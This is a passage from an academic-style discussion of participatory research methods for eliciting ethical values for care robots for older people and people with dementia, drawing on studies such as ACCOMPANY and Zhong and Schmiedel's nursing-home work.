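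Trials in people's homes also exclude those who might damage the equipment or get hurt. Arthanat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Co-Design of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Innovations for Healthy Aging*, excluded couples in which the person receiving care was "non-compliant" or had a history of aggression that made the trial unsafe. This is understandable, but a framework based on such a trial gives little guidance on how a robot should treat someone who shouts at it, and many care homes will have such a resident.

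A team can correct some of this by recruiting through several channels, lending people an internet connection, and asking a care home to list all its eligible residents instead of suggesting some. It should also record who declined and why, since people who refuse to have a robot in the house probably hold some of the values it threatens. The team should state any remaining limits in the framework's scope, such as "tested with couples living together", so that the next user knows about them.

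### Including people with dementia or little speech

Carers can easily outnumber people with dementia in studies of robots meant for people with dementia. An online survey by Green, Dao and colleagues (2026), *Social robot design preferences as reported by stakeholders*, had answers from 11 people with dementia, 90 informal carers, 11 formal carers and four healthcare providers. An average of all the answers would mostly reflect the informal carers' preferences. Sometimes no people with dementia take part. *Evaluation of Personas and Daily Activity Maps to Inform Clinical Care* examined profiles of fictional people with dementia, intended to help train and design robots. The 15 people who judged how credible and complete the profiles were included only carers, healthcare providers and robot designers.

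Limprayoon and colleagues show that people with dementia can influence a design directly if they have something to hold. Their robot, Ommie, is a soft tabletop device whose body expands and contracts to guide deep breathing. In a one-hour first session, four people with dementia tried it while three care partners watched and an occupational therapist mediated. The participants did not find its microfibre sweater soothing and asked for visual cues, and the care partners wanted to take part. The researchers then gave Ommie a knitted sweater and a tablet, and added singing and an introduction in which the person with dementia and the care partner are both asked to put their hands on the robot.

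One couple came back for a two-hour session with the new version. The care partner said the robot nodded so often during the songs that it might draw her partner's attention away from her, so the team reduced the nodding. She wanted the singing to be something the two of them did together, a value that a designer might have missed by treating her comment as a complaint about animation.

When the 17 pairs tried the final version, the researchers interviewed them after each activity and studied videos of the sessions for touch, eye contact, humming and laughter. Some people with dementia had trouble understanding the questions, so the interviews have gaps. Video can partly fill them, but it takes interpretation, since a smile during a song might be a response to the robot, the song or the spouse. When asking about daily living skills, the team started with the person with dementia and then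 checked the answers with the care partner. The same order would suit questions about values.

### What consent requires

Consent to research normally depends on capacity, the ability to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it up and communicate a decision. A study could admit only people who have this capacity, or it could adapt the consent process. According to *Characterizing Emergency Department Disposition Conversations for Persons Living With Dementia*, the first option makes a sample less representative.

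Under the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales, researchers begin by presuming that a person has capacity. *A feasibility randomised controlled trial of Empowered Conversations* describes how a team applied this presumption by using easy-to-read forms, explaining the study in several ways, and choosing a time and place that suited the person. If someone still seemed to lack capacity, the researchers asked a personal consultee, usually the carer, for their views on the person taking part.

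Researchers disagree about how to check participants' understanding. The emergency-department study uses a formal scale. *Trust, consistency and transparency* avoided such tools because they can harm rapport with participants. *Supporting the Well-Being of People Living With Dementia and Their Family Carers* describes a gentler check, a conversation in which people say in their own words what they are agreeing to. For a robot trial, "it will remind me about my tablets, and there's a camera in the kitchen" would be a good answer.

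People who lack capacity can often still give assent (a positive sign of agreement) or dissent. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, a guide published in May 2026, recommends seeking assent or allowing dissent by default, but adds that assent cannot authorise enrolment without a surrogate's consent. Practice varies on this. In *Use of dementia care technologies to increase engagement*, a study on a specialist ward, an assistant judged assent from patients' words, faces and body language. The researchers informed families through posters and collected no names or record numbers. That may be adequate for a brief activity with anonymous records, but it would be a weak basis for putting a robot with cameras in somebody's bedroom.

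Consent can also lapse. In Dewing's five-step method of process consent, which *Providing appropriate health and social care for people with dementia* applied in prisons, researchers learn about the person beforehand, establish whether they have capacity, obtain initial consent, keep checking it during the study and give feedback at the end. The repeated checks matter most when a robot stays for months. Someone who agreed in March may have forgotten by May why the robot is there, and if she keeps turning it to face the wall, the team should treat that as a refusal.

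### Comparing the forms of session

| Form | What it can reveal | What it costs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Personal history and private objections | About an hour per person, then transcription and coding | People guess about a robot they have never met, and try to be helpful |
| Focus group | People's reasons, and how they answer each other's objections | A good moderator and a time that suits everyone | Confident speakers set the tone |
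| Value cards | What people put first, in a form that is easy to compare | Little beyond careful wording | Short answers that hide different meanings |
| Written scenario | How people would settle a particular conflict | Time to write and pilot it | The story limits what people think about |
| One-day workshop | First reactions to real machines | Robots, facilitators and note-takers | Novelty, and silence about long-term use |
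| Co-design over months with a robot at home | Routines, irritations and changes of mind | Technical support, and a lot of the participants' time | Few participants, some of whom drop out |

Participants' wish to be helpful is easy to underestimate. One of Ostrowski and colleagues' participants, interviewed as one of a pair, recalled that they had both struggled to avoid disappointing the researchers. People who feel this way will come up with a wish for a robot if someone asks for one. Interviews are more reliable when people stray from the question. One participant, discussing robots in care, described a relative putting in eye drops, going over the plan for the day and saying good morning, and decided against using a robot there at all. The researchers found 229 possible stories of this sort in their transcripts and analysed 29 of them.

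Written scenarios, by contrast, keep everyone on the same problem. Winkle and colleagues make this point about focus groups that used prepared scenarios to discuss care robots with older people and their carers, but add that the scenarios may have limited the discussion. Cards can also limit discussion, so a pack should include blank ones, as Winkle and colleagues' did when therapists ranked the reasons why patients do or don't exercise.

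For teams that don't yet have a robot in mind, *Improving Inclusivity in Robotics Design* (2022) compared workshops based on Community Philosophy, LEGO Serious Play and Design Thinking as ways to bring disabled people's wider values and experiences into the early design of care robots.

### Mutual shaping in a single session

In 2010 the roboticist Selma Šabanović proposed "mutual shaping", the idea that people change how a robot is used while the robot changes what they do. She offered it as an alternative to the assumption that society must adapt to whatever robots can do. When she and a colleague watched nursing home residents with PARO, a robotic seal, they saw that other people often prompted its use and that staff began to steer certain residents towards it. *LEADOR* (Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan, 2021) lists four practices that follow from her view: testing robots where people will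 use them, studying the whole setting, basing the design on that setting rather than on the technology, and including the people affected in deciding what the robot is for.

Winkle and colleagues had earlier fitted part of this into one focus group of 60 to 100 minutes, which they ran five times with a total of 19 therapists. Their guide has four steps:

1. Treat the participants as experts, and let them talk broadly before they hear the researchers' plan.
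2. Ask how they work now, without a robot.
3. Halfway through, explain the project and demonstrate the robot.
4. Return to the earlier questions.

In the demonstration, Pepper coached the moderator through doing a wrist exercise and preparing a microwave meal. Participants raised concerns that a list of functions would leave out. In four of the five groups, someone worried that patients would come to depend on the robot. One therapist said that a robot that fetched tea would be popular, but patients would then not be getting up themselves. In Sorell and Draper's terms, such a robot would make life easier but reduce enablement.

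The therapists also filled in a questionnaire before and after the session. Their answers became more favourable to robots on six of seven statements, including that using social robots in therapy was a good idea. The exception was whether patients might find the robots intimidating. Winkle and colleagues count the increased acceptance as a benefit of mutual learning, but it is also a warning for a team testing values, because the session may have persuaded the therapists as well as informed them. The talk presented evidence that robots encourage exercise and stressed that this robot would not replace therapists, and there was no comparison group that did not hear the talk. A team can guard against this effect by recording participants' views before the demonstration and keeping the record. It could also let participants see the robot mishear somebody.

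The method's designers acknowledge that it also needs repeating. *Continuous Focus Groups* (2026) describes three rounds with therapists in an autism programme that used the humanoid robot iCub. The first followed a demonstration, and the others followed phases of robot-assisted training. Twenty-four therapists attended the first round, 16 the second and 20 the third, depending on who was available. When attendance varies like this, a team that hears a new opinion in the second round should check whether a participant has changed her mind or the opinion comes from someone who missed the first round.

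### A year of co-design with older adults

The 28 older Americans took part in a much longer process, from April 2019 to April 2020. They were aged 70 to 94, with an average age of 79.5, and 15 were women. The process had seven stages: a first interview, a picture-making session, at least a month living with the robot, a debriefing, a session programming it with simple blocks, a three-hour meeting to write design guidelines, and a final interview. The robot was Jibo, a social robot with a touchscreen and a body that turns and sways. *Promising directions for human-robot interactions defined by older adults* (Ostrowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the first and last interviews.

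Both interviews covered areas of life where a robot might help. The researchers rated the group's response to each area as green (welcome), yellow (promising, with reservations) or red (unwanted).

| Focus area | First interview | Final interview |
|---|---|---|
| Taking medication | Green | Green |
| Memory | Green | Green |
| Exercise and physical therapy | Green | Green |
| Connecting with others | Yellow | Yellow |
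| Monitoring body signals | Yellow | Yellow |
| Emotional wellness | Yellow | Yellow |
| Managing money | Red | Dropped |

People readily accepted reminders, scheduling, stored information, jokes and fun facts. They resisted tracking, emotional support and anything that involved sharing sensitive information. Their reasons were much the same throughout: they might lose abilities by relying on the robot, other people might access their data, and a machine lacks human warmth. They also doubted its competence in matters such as medicine. Some objections were milder, such as already having a good system for refilling prescriptions or thinking that emotional support would suit someone who lived alone.

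Ostrowski and colleagues conclude that a year of experience left the overall judgements unchanged but made people more certain of them. The colours support the first claim well, but the list of functions that the researchers said people readily accepted did change. It included encouragement and coaching after the first interviews, but only administrative help and light entertainment after the last. For someone designing a robot to get Edith walking, that difference could matter more than the unchanged green for exercise. However, only 75% of the participants gave a final interview, partly because the pandemic had begun, so the change may be due to who remained in the study.

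The claim about certainty is weaker, because it rests on how people talked, and the interview format had changed. Participants had found the long series of spoken questions tedious, so in the final interview they sorted cards into "yes", "maybe" and "no". The cards often produced shorter answers, as the researchers acknowledge, and short answers can sound firm even when the speaker is unsure. However, the participants themselves thought that hosting the robot had mattered. One said that just talking about it "wouldn't have been the same thing".

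Another result depended on the setting. In the interviews, people were wary of emotional support. At the guidelines meeting, small groups proposed priorities and everyone voted on them. There, "role and personality", which included an empathetic character, averaged 87% support, close to the 90% for assistant-like tasks and well above the 67% for being able to program the robot. Neither format alone would have revealed this difference. People may want a robot that has a pleasant manner but doesn't offer emotional support, or they may vote more generously in a group.

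Jibo could hold only limited conversations, so some of the complaints about unnatural interaction may not apply to robots that use current language models. The concern about being watched has persisted. Arthanat and colleagues, from the New Hampshire group that works with the Stretch robots, placed a Stretch 3 with five married couples for one to six months. In four of the couples, one partner had dementia. The carers disliked cameras in the home, especially in bedrooms and bathrooms, even though the system processed its images locally.

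Long stays bring out problems that people may not think to mention in a workshop. Reminders at fixed times did not suit people whose days varied, so the team made the morning routine start when the person woke up. The robot got stuck on rugs, and some carers felt they had to "baby-sit" it. Taking part was also work, because participants had to keep a journal and give an interview of 45 to 90 minutes each month. Only three couples provided results on the goals they had set for the robot, and one of these couples moved away after about a month because of declining health.

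The carers set those goals in consultation with the person they looked after. In one home, the robot watched for attempts to get out of bed, told the person not to stand and alerted the carer. The researchers report two occasions when this worked. It may have prevented a bad fall, but goals that a carer set and scored cannot show whether the person in bed would have chosen to be stopped.

### Recognising token participation

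Participation is token when people attend, talk and appear in the acknowledgements, but nothing they say could make a difference. Tokenism is a common charge because inviting people is easier than giving up control. Ostrowski and colleagues note that participatory design takes a great deal of time and money and requires researchers to give participants considerable control. Spending longer with participants does not prevent tokenism, and even a short consultation can be honest. If a hospital asks ten nurses whether a robot is too loud and lowers its volume in response, the nurses have had a small but real say.

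The first test of participation is whether anything could still be changed. Ommie's sweater, instructions and nodding all changed after people with dementia and their partners had tried it. In many projects, participation ends too early for that. Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan observe that users and experts usually help with the early ideas, and engineers then program the behaviour alone. In their own method, an expert such as a therapist or fitness instructor teaches the robot while it is working with people. The behaviour stays open to change for longer, but only the expert can change it. Edith's physiotherapist, for example, could teach the robot when to ask again while it practised on Edith.

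It also matters who set the agenda. As Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan define the terms, researchers in user-centred design typically set the questions from their own assumptions, while participants in participatory design have equal authority. Many studies fall in between. The therapists in Winkle and colleagues' study could propose any use for a robot in the first half of the session, but in the second half they commented on a use the researchers had already chosen. Ostrowski and colleagues write in their 2021 article that they identified the seven focus areas with participants, and in their 2024 article that earlier research informed the areas. Either way, the participants got money management removed, which is better evidence of influence than a statement that everyone was a partner. Martin, Teng and Robillard (2025), in *Co‐creating an Outcome Measure for Social Robots in Dementia Care*,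 involve people earlier still. A standing group of eight older adults advises on the whole project, and in ten workshops 51 people, including some with dementia, discussed which effects of a robot are worth measuring.

Finally, a reader can check whether researchers took the results back to participants in time for them to object. Arthanat and colleagues discussed their interpretations with the couples at the next monthly interview, whereas Boudouraki and colleagues describe no such step in their workshop. A written summary months later is of little use to people with dementia. It is better to return soon with the altered robot, as Limprayoon and colleagues did, because someone who has forgotten the first session can still say whether the sweater feels nice.

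## Testing a framework with scenarios: the ACCOMPANY study

Most people find it easier to say whether a robot should call the family when an old man falls than to say how much they value autonomy. Researchers therefore often test a list of values with scenarios, short stories in which a fictional user and the people around them disagree about what a robot should do. One large and well-documented example is ACCOMPANY (Acceptable Robotics Companions for Ageing Years), an EU project that began in October 2011 and ran for three years. Its researchers used scenarios to test Sorell and Draper's framework, which ranks autonomy above independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness.

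### The robot and the questions

The project's engineers worked with Care-O-bot 3, a mobile robot with an arm and a tablet computer. It could fetch things, learn its user's routine and operate by itself in a home full of sensors. The engineers were also developing a "mask" that would simulate a companion's reactions, such as alarm when a plant fell over, or annoyance when the user called for urgent help too often. The intended user was an older person who lived alone and could make her own decisions, but whose declining health and memory might soon force her to leave her home.

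Draper and Sorell wrote a first version of the framework for the project in *Identification and discussion of relevant ethical norms* (2012). They then wanted to know whether older people and carers would appeal to the same six values unprompted, whether they would also put autonomy first, and whether they would raise a value that was missing. They did not show participants the framework. The main account of the results is *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016).

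### The four scenarios

Marie, 78, has leg ulcers that heal better if she moves about. Several times a day the robot suggests a walk to the window, but walking is uncomfortable and she is afraid of falling, so she stays in her chair. The nurse has suggested that she go to the kitchen with the robot and let it carry her drink back, but Marie sends it alone. She is grateful for its reminders about antibiotics but not for those about putting her leg up, which she hardly ever forgets to do. When the nurse asks, she says she is moving around more. Her autonomy conflicts with her enablement, independence and safety, and with the nurse's wish for accurate information, which makes privacy an issue.

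Frank, 89, uses the robot about once a month to talk about fishing with a childhood friend, and these conversations cheer him up for days. His daughter worries that the friend will die and leave him with nobody. She wants the robot to encourage him to join an online fishing forum, but he says he is too old to make new friends. The scenario presents a conflict between autonomy and social connectedness.

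Nina, 70, has become irritable since a stroke. She shouts at her daughter, who dreads visiting, and two cleaners have refused to come back. She is usually polite to her friends, though. Her robot won't help until she says please and thank you, and Nina insists that somebody reprogram it to do as she asks. Her autonomy and independence are at stake, but so are her relationships with the people who look after her.

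In one scenario, the autonomy and privacy of Louis, who is 75, conflict with his safety. He falls about once a week and can usually get up with the robot's help. Recently he lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law took turns to sit with him until he recovered. They have since taken away his walking sticks so that he has to use a frame. They want the robot to alert them whenever he falls and to block the poker site where he often loses money. Louis doesn't want them rushing round every time he falls, and he says the money is his own.

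Participants recognised the characters in the scenarios from their own lives. One older Dutch participant said of Marie, "I'm also such a person", and a participant in Birmingham had had a neighbour like Nina who had recently died. This realism helped because participants with no experience of robots could still draw on their experience of difficult relatives and tired carers.

### Who took part, and how the groups worked

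Four organisations ran the focus groups: Zuyd University of Applied Sciences in the Netherlands, the universities of Hertfordshire and Birmingham in the UK, and MADoPA, a French centre for technology that helps older people stay at home. The numbers below come from *Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People* (Draper, Sorell and colleagues, 2014).

| Kind of group | France | Netherlands | UK | Total |
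|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 3 groups, 19 people | 2 groups, 10 people | 4 groups, 26 people | 9 groups, 55 people |
| Informal carers | 3 groups, 15 people | 2 groups, 11 people | 1 group, 4 people | 6 groups, 30 people |
| Formal carers | 3 groups, 18 people | 2 groups, 14 people | 1 group, 6 people | 6 groups, 38 people |
| All | 9 groups, 52 people | 6 groups, 35 people | 6 groups, 36 people | 21 groups, 123 people |

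The sample is large for a qualitative study, but the groups are uneven in size. Only ten British carers took part, so the study is much better suited to comparing older people with carers than to comparing countries.

Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016) report in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?* that the teams found older people through care organisations, except in Birmingham, where the participants belonged to a panel called the Birmingham 1000 Elders. The teams looked for people over 60 who lived at home, received home care and had no cognitive decline. The informal carers looked after an older person at least weekly, or had done so in the past year. The formal carers included care workers, nurses, psychologists and managers, and all but one were women.

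At each site, one facilitator ran all the groups in the local language. The facilitators shared a topic guide of open questions and prompts, and agreed beforehand how to use it. They explained a scenario, asked for people's thoughts and followed up with the prompts. Most participants had already encountered the robot or attended an earlier project session, while those in Birmingham watched a short video of the robot.

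### From transcripts to themes

Twelve of the 21 transcripts were available in English. Six came from the British groups, and the French and Dutch teams each translated one transcript for each kind of group. Draper and Sorell coded these twelve, combining directed coding for the six values with a more open procedure called framework analysis. In framework analysis, researchers read the transcripts several times, label passages, compare and sort the quotations, arrange them by theme and map how the themes connect. After the coders and facilitators had agreed on the themes, the French and Dutch facilitators coded the other nine transcripts in the original languages, looking for new themes and for anything that contradicted the agreed ones. All the facilitators then checked the combined report of about 70 pages.

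Accounts differ on who coded the twelve transcripts. According to the main article, Draper and Sorell both coded them independently and largely agreed. Draper and colleagues write that Draper coded them and Sorell independently checked her work. Checking is a weaker safeguard because it is easier to accept a plausible label than to choose the same one independently. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, add that nobody formally measured the agreement between coders.

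### What participants said about the values

All three kinds of group thought that old age alone was no reason to take decisions away from someone. They gave less weight to the wishes of people who were losing their mental abilities, particularly if a choice was dangerous or depended on a reluctant carer. They also disliked pressure from a robot more than pressure from a person. Some saw the robot's tirelessness as an advantage, but others feared it would wear people down. Participants wanted a limit on how long the robot could insist, partly because its user might depend on it. For example, if it refused to fetch Marie's water, she might become dehydrated before she agreed to walk to the kitchen.

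Views on enablement depended on what the robot was meant to change. People readily accepted reminders to take medicine. They were more divided about using a robot to discourage smoking, drinking, a poor diet or inactivity, and most disliked the idea of it correcting Nina's character. In *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, Draper, Sorell and colleagues suggest that a reminder helps people carry out their own plans, whereas training in manners interferes with who they are. The Dutch groups of older people were more willing to let the robot encourage politeness, and some thought that Nina should be polite even to a machine. There were only two of these groups, with ten people in all, so their views may not reflect a national difference.

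Independence got little attention. A few people noticed that someone who relies on a robot to fetch things may eventually lose the ability to do it themselves. When clients said they were paying to have things done for them, one French carer told them they were paying for help to do things themselves. Bedaf and colleagues found that carers raised independence when discussing Marie, but none of the older people's groups did. These findings are weak support for including independence as a separate value. It may matter more to the people who will have to provide extra care, or older people may express the same concern as a wish to stay in control.

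Most older participants were happy for a nurse or doctor to see health information from the robot, but less happy for relatives to. One Dutch participant asked why Louis's daughters-in-law needed his blood pressure readings if his doctor already had them. Formal carers tended to discuss privacy in terms of their professional rules, but some also feared that the robot would record how they worked and that somebody would use the record against them. These opinions are hard to turn into a rule about data, because participants had no clear idea of what the robot would record.

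Older people and informal carers valued social connectedness both for its own sake and because a neighbour might notice that the shutters had stayed closed. Formal carers said less about it and focused on what their visits offered that a robot could not. Several participants pointed out that being alone is different from being lonely, but most still wanted Frank to try the forum. They tended to doubt that online friendships were real. One French participant wondered why people call a conversation on a screen "virtual" but not one on the telephone.

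### Where safety came before autonomy

Louis's falls were the clearest exception to putting autonomy first. In every group, the predominant view was that the robot should call for help after a serious fall even if he had told it not to. The usual compromise was to give him time to get up first. A Dutch carer suggested an alarm if he stayed in the same place for ten minutes. Participants would have let Louis choose whom the robot alerted and, within narrow limits, how soon, but would not have let him switch the alerts off. They never agreed on an exact threshold and were vague about when he would come to harm.

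The same people were more lenient about his poker. Many said he could spend his money as he liked, although some would have limited his stakes or blocked the site to keep him out of debt. Participants therefore put safety first when the risk was serious physical harm, but much less clearly when it was financial.

Participants sometimes also gave safety as a reason for the robot to obey. Several were alarmed that Nina's robot could refuse to help her, because she might come to harm while it waited for her to say "please".

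The details of the scenario make the result for falls less surprising. Louis has already spent hours on the floor after a fall, caught an infection and needed days of extra care, so participants did not have to estimate the danger. The study shows that people want an alert when they know of such an accident, but it does not show what they would say about a man who falls once a year and has always got up again.

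### Three ways of settling a conflict

Participants usually tried to find an arrangement that everyone could accept, rather than treating a scenario as a choice between two values. Draper and Sorell identify three ways participants did this.

The most common suggestion was to get the people in the story talking. Older participants usually proposed compromises, such as giving Frank "a taste" of the forum and dropping the subject if he didn't like it. Informal carers relied more on persuasion, and some participants approved of trickery. Formal carers spoke of negotiation. One suggested letting Marie decide when to walk, so that her walk didn't clash with her favourite television programme.

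The groups differed more sharply over what should happen if talking failed. Older people tended to think the older person's wishes should then prevail. Informal carers expected to have to give in eventually. Formal carers accepted that they could not force anyone, but they conceded less. A carer in Hertfordshire called fall alerts "the bare minimum" that Louis's carers would need to go on supporting him at home. Formal carers also pointed out that they had to divide their time fairly among several clients, a problem that doesn't arise when one considers only Louis.

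These differences between the groups are only tendencies. Several of the older participants had been carers themselves, and some of the informal carers had once been paid carers. The main article illustrates informal carers' preference for persuasion with a remark it labels as coming from a group of older people.

Both kinds of carer also misjudged older people by expecting them to resist having a robot. One recalled that their father would have told people to switch it off. The older participants mostly took the robot's presence for granted and discussed how it should behave. However, most of them had already agreed to take part in a robotics project, so they were probably more open to robots than that father was.

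Nearly everyone doubted that a robot could persuade Marie to walk. They thought a person had to explain why walking mattered and notice when it hurt too much. This was a fair assessment of Care-O-bot 3 in 2014, when it could only simulate a discussion. Robots that use current language models can answer objections much more fluently, so the doubt about their ability to persuade is out of date. The worry about a machine that never stops asking may have become more serious, because it can now keep producing new arguments.

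Participants also settled conflicts by giving the robot a role, which the scenarios had deliberately left open, and applying the usual rules for that role. They treated it as a servant, a companion, a machine, a healthcare worker or an extension of one. When they discussed Nina, many thought of it as a servant or an appliance, which should do what it is told however rude the request. When they discussed Louis's falls, they thought of it as a carer, who would not leave a man lying on the floor. They treated the poker as a matter of professional conduct. One older participant compared it to a nurse coming in and suggesting a game, which nobody would expect. This let people object to the robot's part in the gambling without denying that Louis could gamble some other way.

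Participants also settled conflicts by assuming that the user had made an agreement before the robot arrived, though none of the four stories includes one. They reasoned that if Marie had accepted a robot that would help her walk, she ought to cooperate with it, and many thought it fair to take the robot away if she never did. Draper and Sorell had suggested something similar before the focus groups and later made a user agreement part of their proposals.

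Participants imagined different kinds of agreement. An older participant in Hertfordshire assumed that nobody had told Marie to choose between the robot and a care home, so she had accepted the robot freely and should give it some attention. An informal carer, also in Hertfordshire, wanted users like Louis to sign that they were accepting the robot instead of going into a care home. Both would hold users to their word, but the older participant's reasoning depends on users not facing the pressure that the carer's agreement would put on them.

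### What the test could easily miss

In all four stories, an older person refuses something that somebody else wants. Autonomy is therefore always on one side of the conflict, and the study provides almost no evidence of how people rank the other five values against each other. A team that wanted to know whether people put privacy above enablement would need a different story, perhaps one in which the user has no strong opinion and her daughter and physiotherapist disagree.

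The pattern also affects the search for a seventh value. A group that has just heard about Frank will talk about friendship and the right to say no because those are the story's themes. Draper and Sorell acknowledge that the scenarios almost certainly biased the results. They suggest that other values might have emerged from a story about a robot that expresses affection, and note that no scenario involved several users in one home.

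The coding may have narrowed the results further. Participants did not use the word "autonomy". Draper and colleagues applied it to any remark that people's wishes should be respected, that it is their life, that they should have control over what happens to them, or that they should not be treated like children. Most of this is reasonable, but the last item could equally belong under dignity. One participant said that a robot should not treat a woman of 70 like "a naughty child", and a team with dignity on its list might well have counted that remark under dignity. A broad heading also collects more remarks, which makes the value look more important.

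Draper and Sorell were also testing their own framework, so they may have recognised their values in the transcripts more readily than a stranger would. The choice of translations may have added to this. According to Jenkins and Draper, the teams translated transcripts that shared many themes with the others, so an unusual discussion was more likely to be coded only by one local coder, who already knew which themes the first coders had found. The instruction to look for contradictions was a sensible precaution, but a local coder who reported one would be disagreeing with the project's two ethicists.

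Participants also raised some issues that the scenario's writers had not planned for. In all three kinds of group, they often said that Louis's sons should deal with him, although the daughters-in-law did the caring. Some gave practical reasons, such as lifting a heavy man or finding him naked in the shower, while others thought that blood relatives had more of a say. Other participants asked whether the robot was worth its cost. These remarks show that a scenario can bring out concerns its writers did not have in mind, provided that the coders have a way to record them. Draper and Sorell concluded that the framework needed no significant revision.

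Participants were also judging a partly imaginary robot. The scenarios described what the project hoped it would do, and people filled in the rest. Some pictured it turning off Marie's television, or standing in front of the screen, until she raised her leg. Nobody considered that it would sometimes have to leave to recharge. In their project report, *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework*, Draper and Sorell (2014) regret not writing this into a scenario. A user whose robot is charging when she needs help might care about reliability, which is not among the six values.

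The roles are another weak point. Draper and Sorell observe that participants tended to pick whichever role supported the conclusion they were arguing for. If so, "a nurse wouldn't do that" was often a justification for an opinion people already held. Such remarks don't establish that users want a robot nurse, because the same group might call it a servant half an hour later. They are still useful for learning which comparisons people find convincing, but not for deciding which role to build.

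### Writing scenarios that can surprise their authors

A scenario test is worth doing only if it could reveal flaws in the framework. The following rules make that more likely, and most of them respond to a particular difficulty in the ACCOMPANY study.

1. Begin with a story in which nothing has gone wrong. Ask what people notice before asking who is right, because a ready-made quarrel tells them what the subject is.

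2. Change who disagrees with whom. Let two residents want the robot at the same time, or let a nurse and a daughter quarrel over something the user doesn't mind. At least one story should leave out the value that the team ranks first.

3. Keep the narrator neutral. Marie's story tells participants that moving about is important for her ulcers and that the robot "knows" she needs encouragement. "The nurse says that walking will help" would leave them free to doubt the nurse.

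4. Write two versions that differ in one fact. Half the groups could hear about Louis without the infection. Jenkins and Draper suggest reversing the genders in his story, which would help to show whether people objected to daughters-in-law because of their sex or because they were not blood relatives.

5. Ask people what they have assumed. Before the discussion, each person can write down who paid for the robot, who can see its data and what its user agreed to. The facilitator can then change one of these assumptions and see whether anyone's answer changes.

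6. Test the roles people propose. If a group says that the robot shouldn't offer poker because a nurse wouldn't, ask whether a nurse would fetch water whenever Marie wanted it. An opinion that survives the comparison is better evidence than one that needs a new role for each story.

7. Include the robot's limits. In some of the stories it should get stuck or go off to charge.

8. Involve somebody who hasn't seen the list. That person can write one of the scenarios, and can code a few transcripts openly before anyone searches them for the team's values. The sample should include the strangest transcript as well as typical ones.

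9. Write down beforehand what you expect and what would change your mind. After the focus groups, Draper and Sorell wrote in the main article that safety might matter more than they had supposed. In the earlier project report, Draper and Sorell say that their original framework had already placed safety from serious harm almost level with autonomy. A dated prediction would have made it clear whether the groups had corrected the framework or confirmed it.

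An opening story for Edith's exercise robot might go as follows. At three o'clock the robot comes into the living room and says it is time to practise in the corridor. Edith is looking out of the window, where her neighbour usually walks past at about this time. Her daughter pays for the robot, and her physiotherapist gets a summary every Friday. Edith doesn't answer, and the robot waits.

The facilitator then asks only what is going on and what people would like to know. One group may talk about whether Edith has refused, another may talk about the Friday summary, and someone may ask why the neighbour never comes in.

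## Deciding whether participants have raised a new value

Suppose a participant who has just heard Edith's story says, "She'd walk if the neighbour walked with her." A researcher could label this remark as enablement, because company would get Edith down the corridor, or as a value the framework lacks, such as doing things together.

Research teams have decided in very different ways whether participants have raised a new value. Zhong and Schmiedel spoke to 23 people at a Swiss nursing home and added eight values to their list. Draper and Sorell drew on the views of 123 people in the ACCOMPANY study and added none. The participants differed, and so did the researchers' methods of turning remarks into values.

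### From a remark to a value

Zhong and Schmiedel studied a therapy robot with six tasks, from accepting an assignment to handing the resident over. The participants were five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. Interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes and began with open questions about what mattered in each task. The researchers showed participants the 14 value cards only after these questions, then asked them to explain their choices. They also held two 90-minute focus groups, one mainly for staff and one for three residents with a carer present.

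The analysis had five steps:

1. One researcher read the transcripts and labelled words, phrases and sentences by open coding, which produced 315 codes.
2. Similar codes were merged, leaving 104. For example, a code about reaching the therapy room without accidents and another about safe guidance became a single code about protecting the resident on the way.
3. The researchers grouped the codes by theme, such as the robot's movement.
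4. They assigned values to the codes. If an interviewee had chosen a card, they used that value. For answers to the open questions, they looked for a match among the 14 values and introduced a new one if they found none.
5. Another team member independently assigned values to the original 315 codes and could also propose new ones. The team settled disagreements by discussion.

The value "individuality" shows how much interpretation it takes to decide whether participants have raised a new value. Some interviewees said that the robot should refer to the resident's biography when making small talk, and they connected this with the "curiosity" card. Zhong and Schmiedel kept that label but added "individuality", because they took the remark to mean that the robot should recognise and respond to each resident's own life.

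The biography remark can reasonably be read as being about individuality, but it could also be about enjoyment, since a chat about one's old job makes a walk more pleasant. The remark suggested a name for the value, and comments on other tasks gave the researchers a stronger reason to keep it. Participants wanted the robot to match each resident's walking speed, and carers and therapists explained that different residents respond to different kinds of encouragement. Some residents also wanted to choose which of the robot's services they used.

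Six of the eight new values came from coding in this way: individuality, collaboration, perceived control, efficiency, care and enjoyment. Participants added the other two themselves. A bystander proposed humour, and a carer proposed mindfulness.

Whether a value is new depends on the list it is compared with. Zhong and Schmiedel defined mindfulness as following events with increased attention, which is close to attentiveness, one of the four moral elements in van Wynsberghe's framework. Zhong and Schmiedel drew on that framework for their 14 cards, but none was called attentiveness. The carer who raised mindfulness may therefore have restored something the researchers lost when they shortened their list.

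To give their 22 values some order, the researchers grouped the results under five core values: safety, autonomy, privacy, care and trust. They placed individuality under care, together with values such as courtesy, calmness and efficiency. They placed perceived control under trust, together with competence, responsibility and collaboration. They left humour, mindfulness and enjoyment out of the detailed discussion because these values had so little support in the data.

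### What the tensions add

Zhong and Schmiedel also found four value tensions, and proposed a way of handling each.

| Tension | What participants wanted | Proposed solution |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and care | Everyone but the residents wanted the robot to encourage people who refused therapy | Explain the benefits, accept a final refusal and notify staff |
| Autonomy and safety | Some residents wanted to return from therapy alone, but carers feared accidents and having to search for them | Negotiate, accept the resident's decision and notify staff |
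| Individuality and privacy | People wanted personal conversation, but relatives did not want the robot to have family information | Talk about current events, and discuss personal matters only if the resident brings them up |
| Collaboration and privacy | Staff wanted reports on residents' physical and mental condition, but a resident expected conversations to stay confidential | Ask for the resident's consent before sharing health information |

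The researchers devised these solutions themselves. One carer, for instance, said safety should come first when a resident could not judge the danger of walking back alone, whereas Zhong and Schmiedel would let the resident decide.

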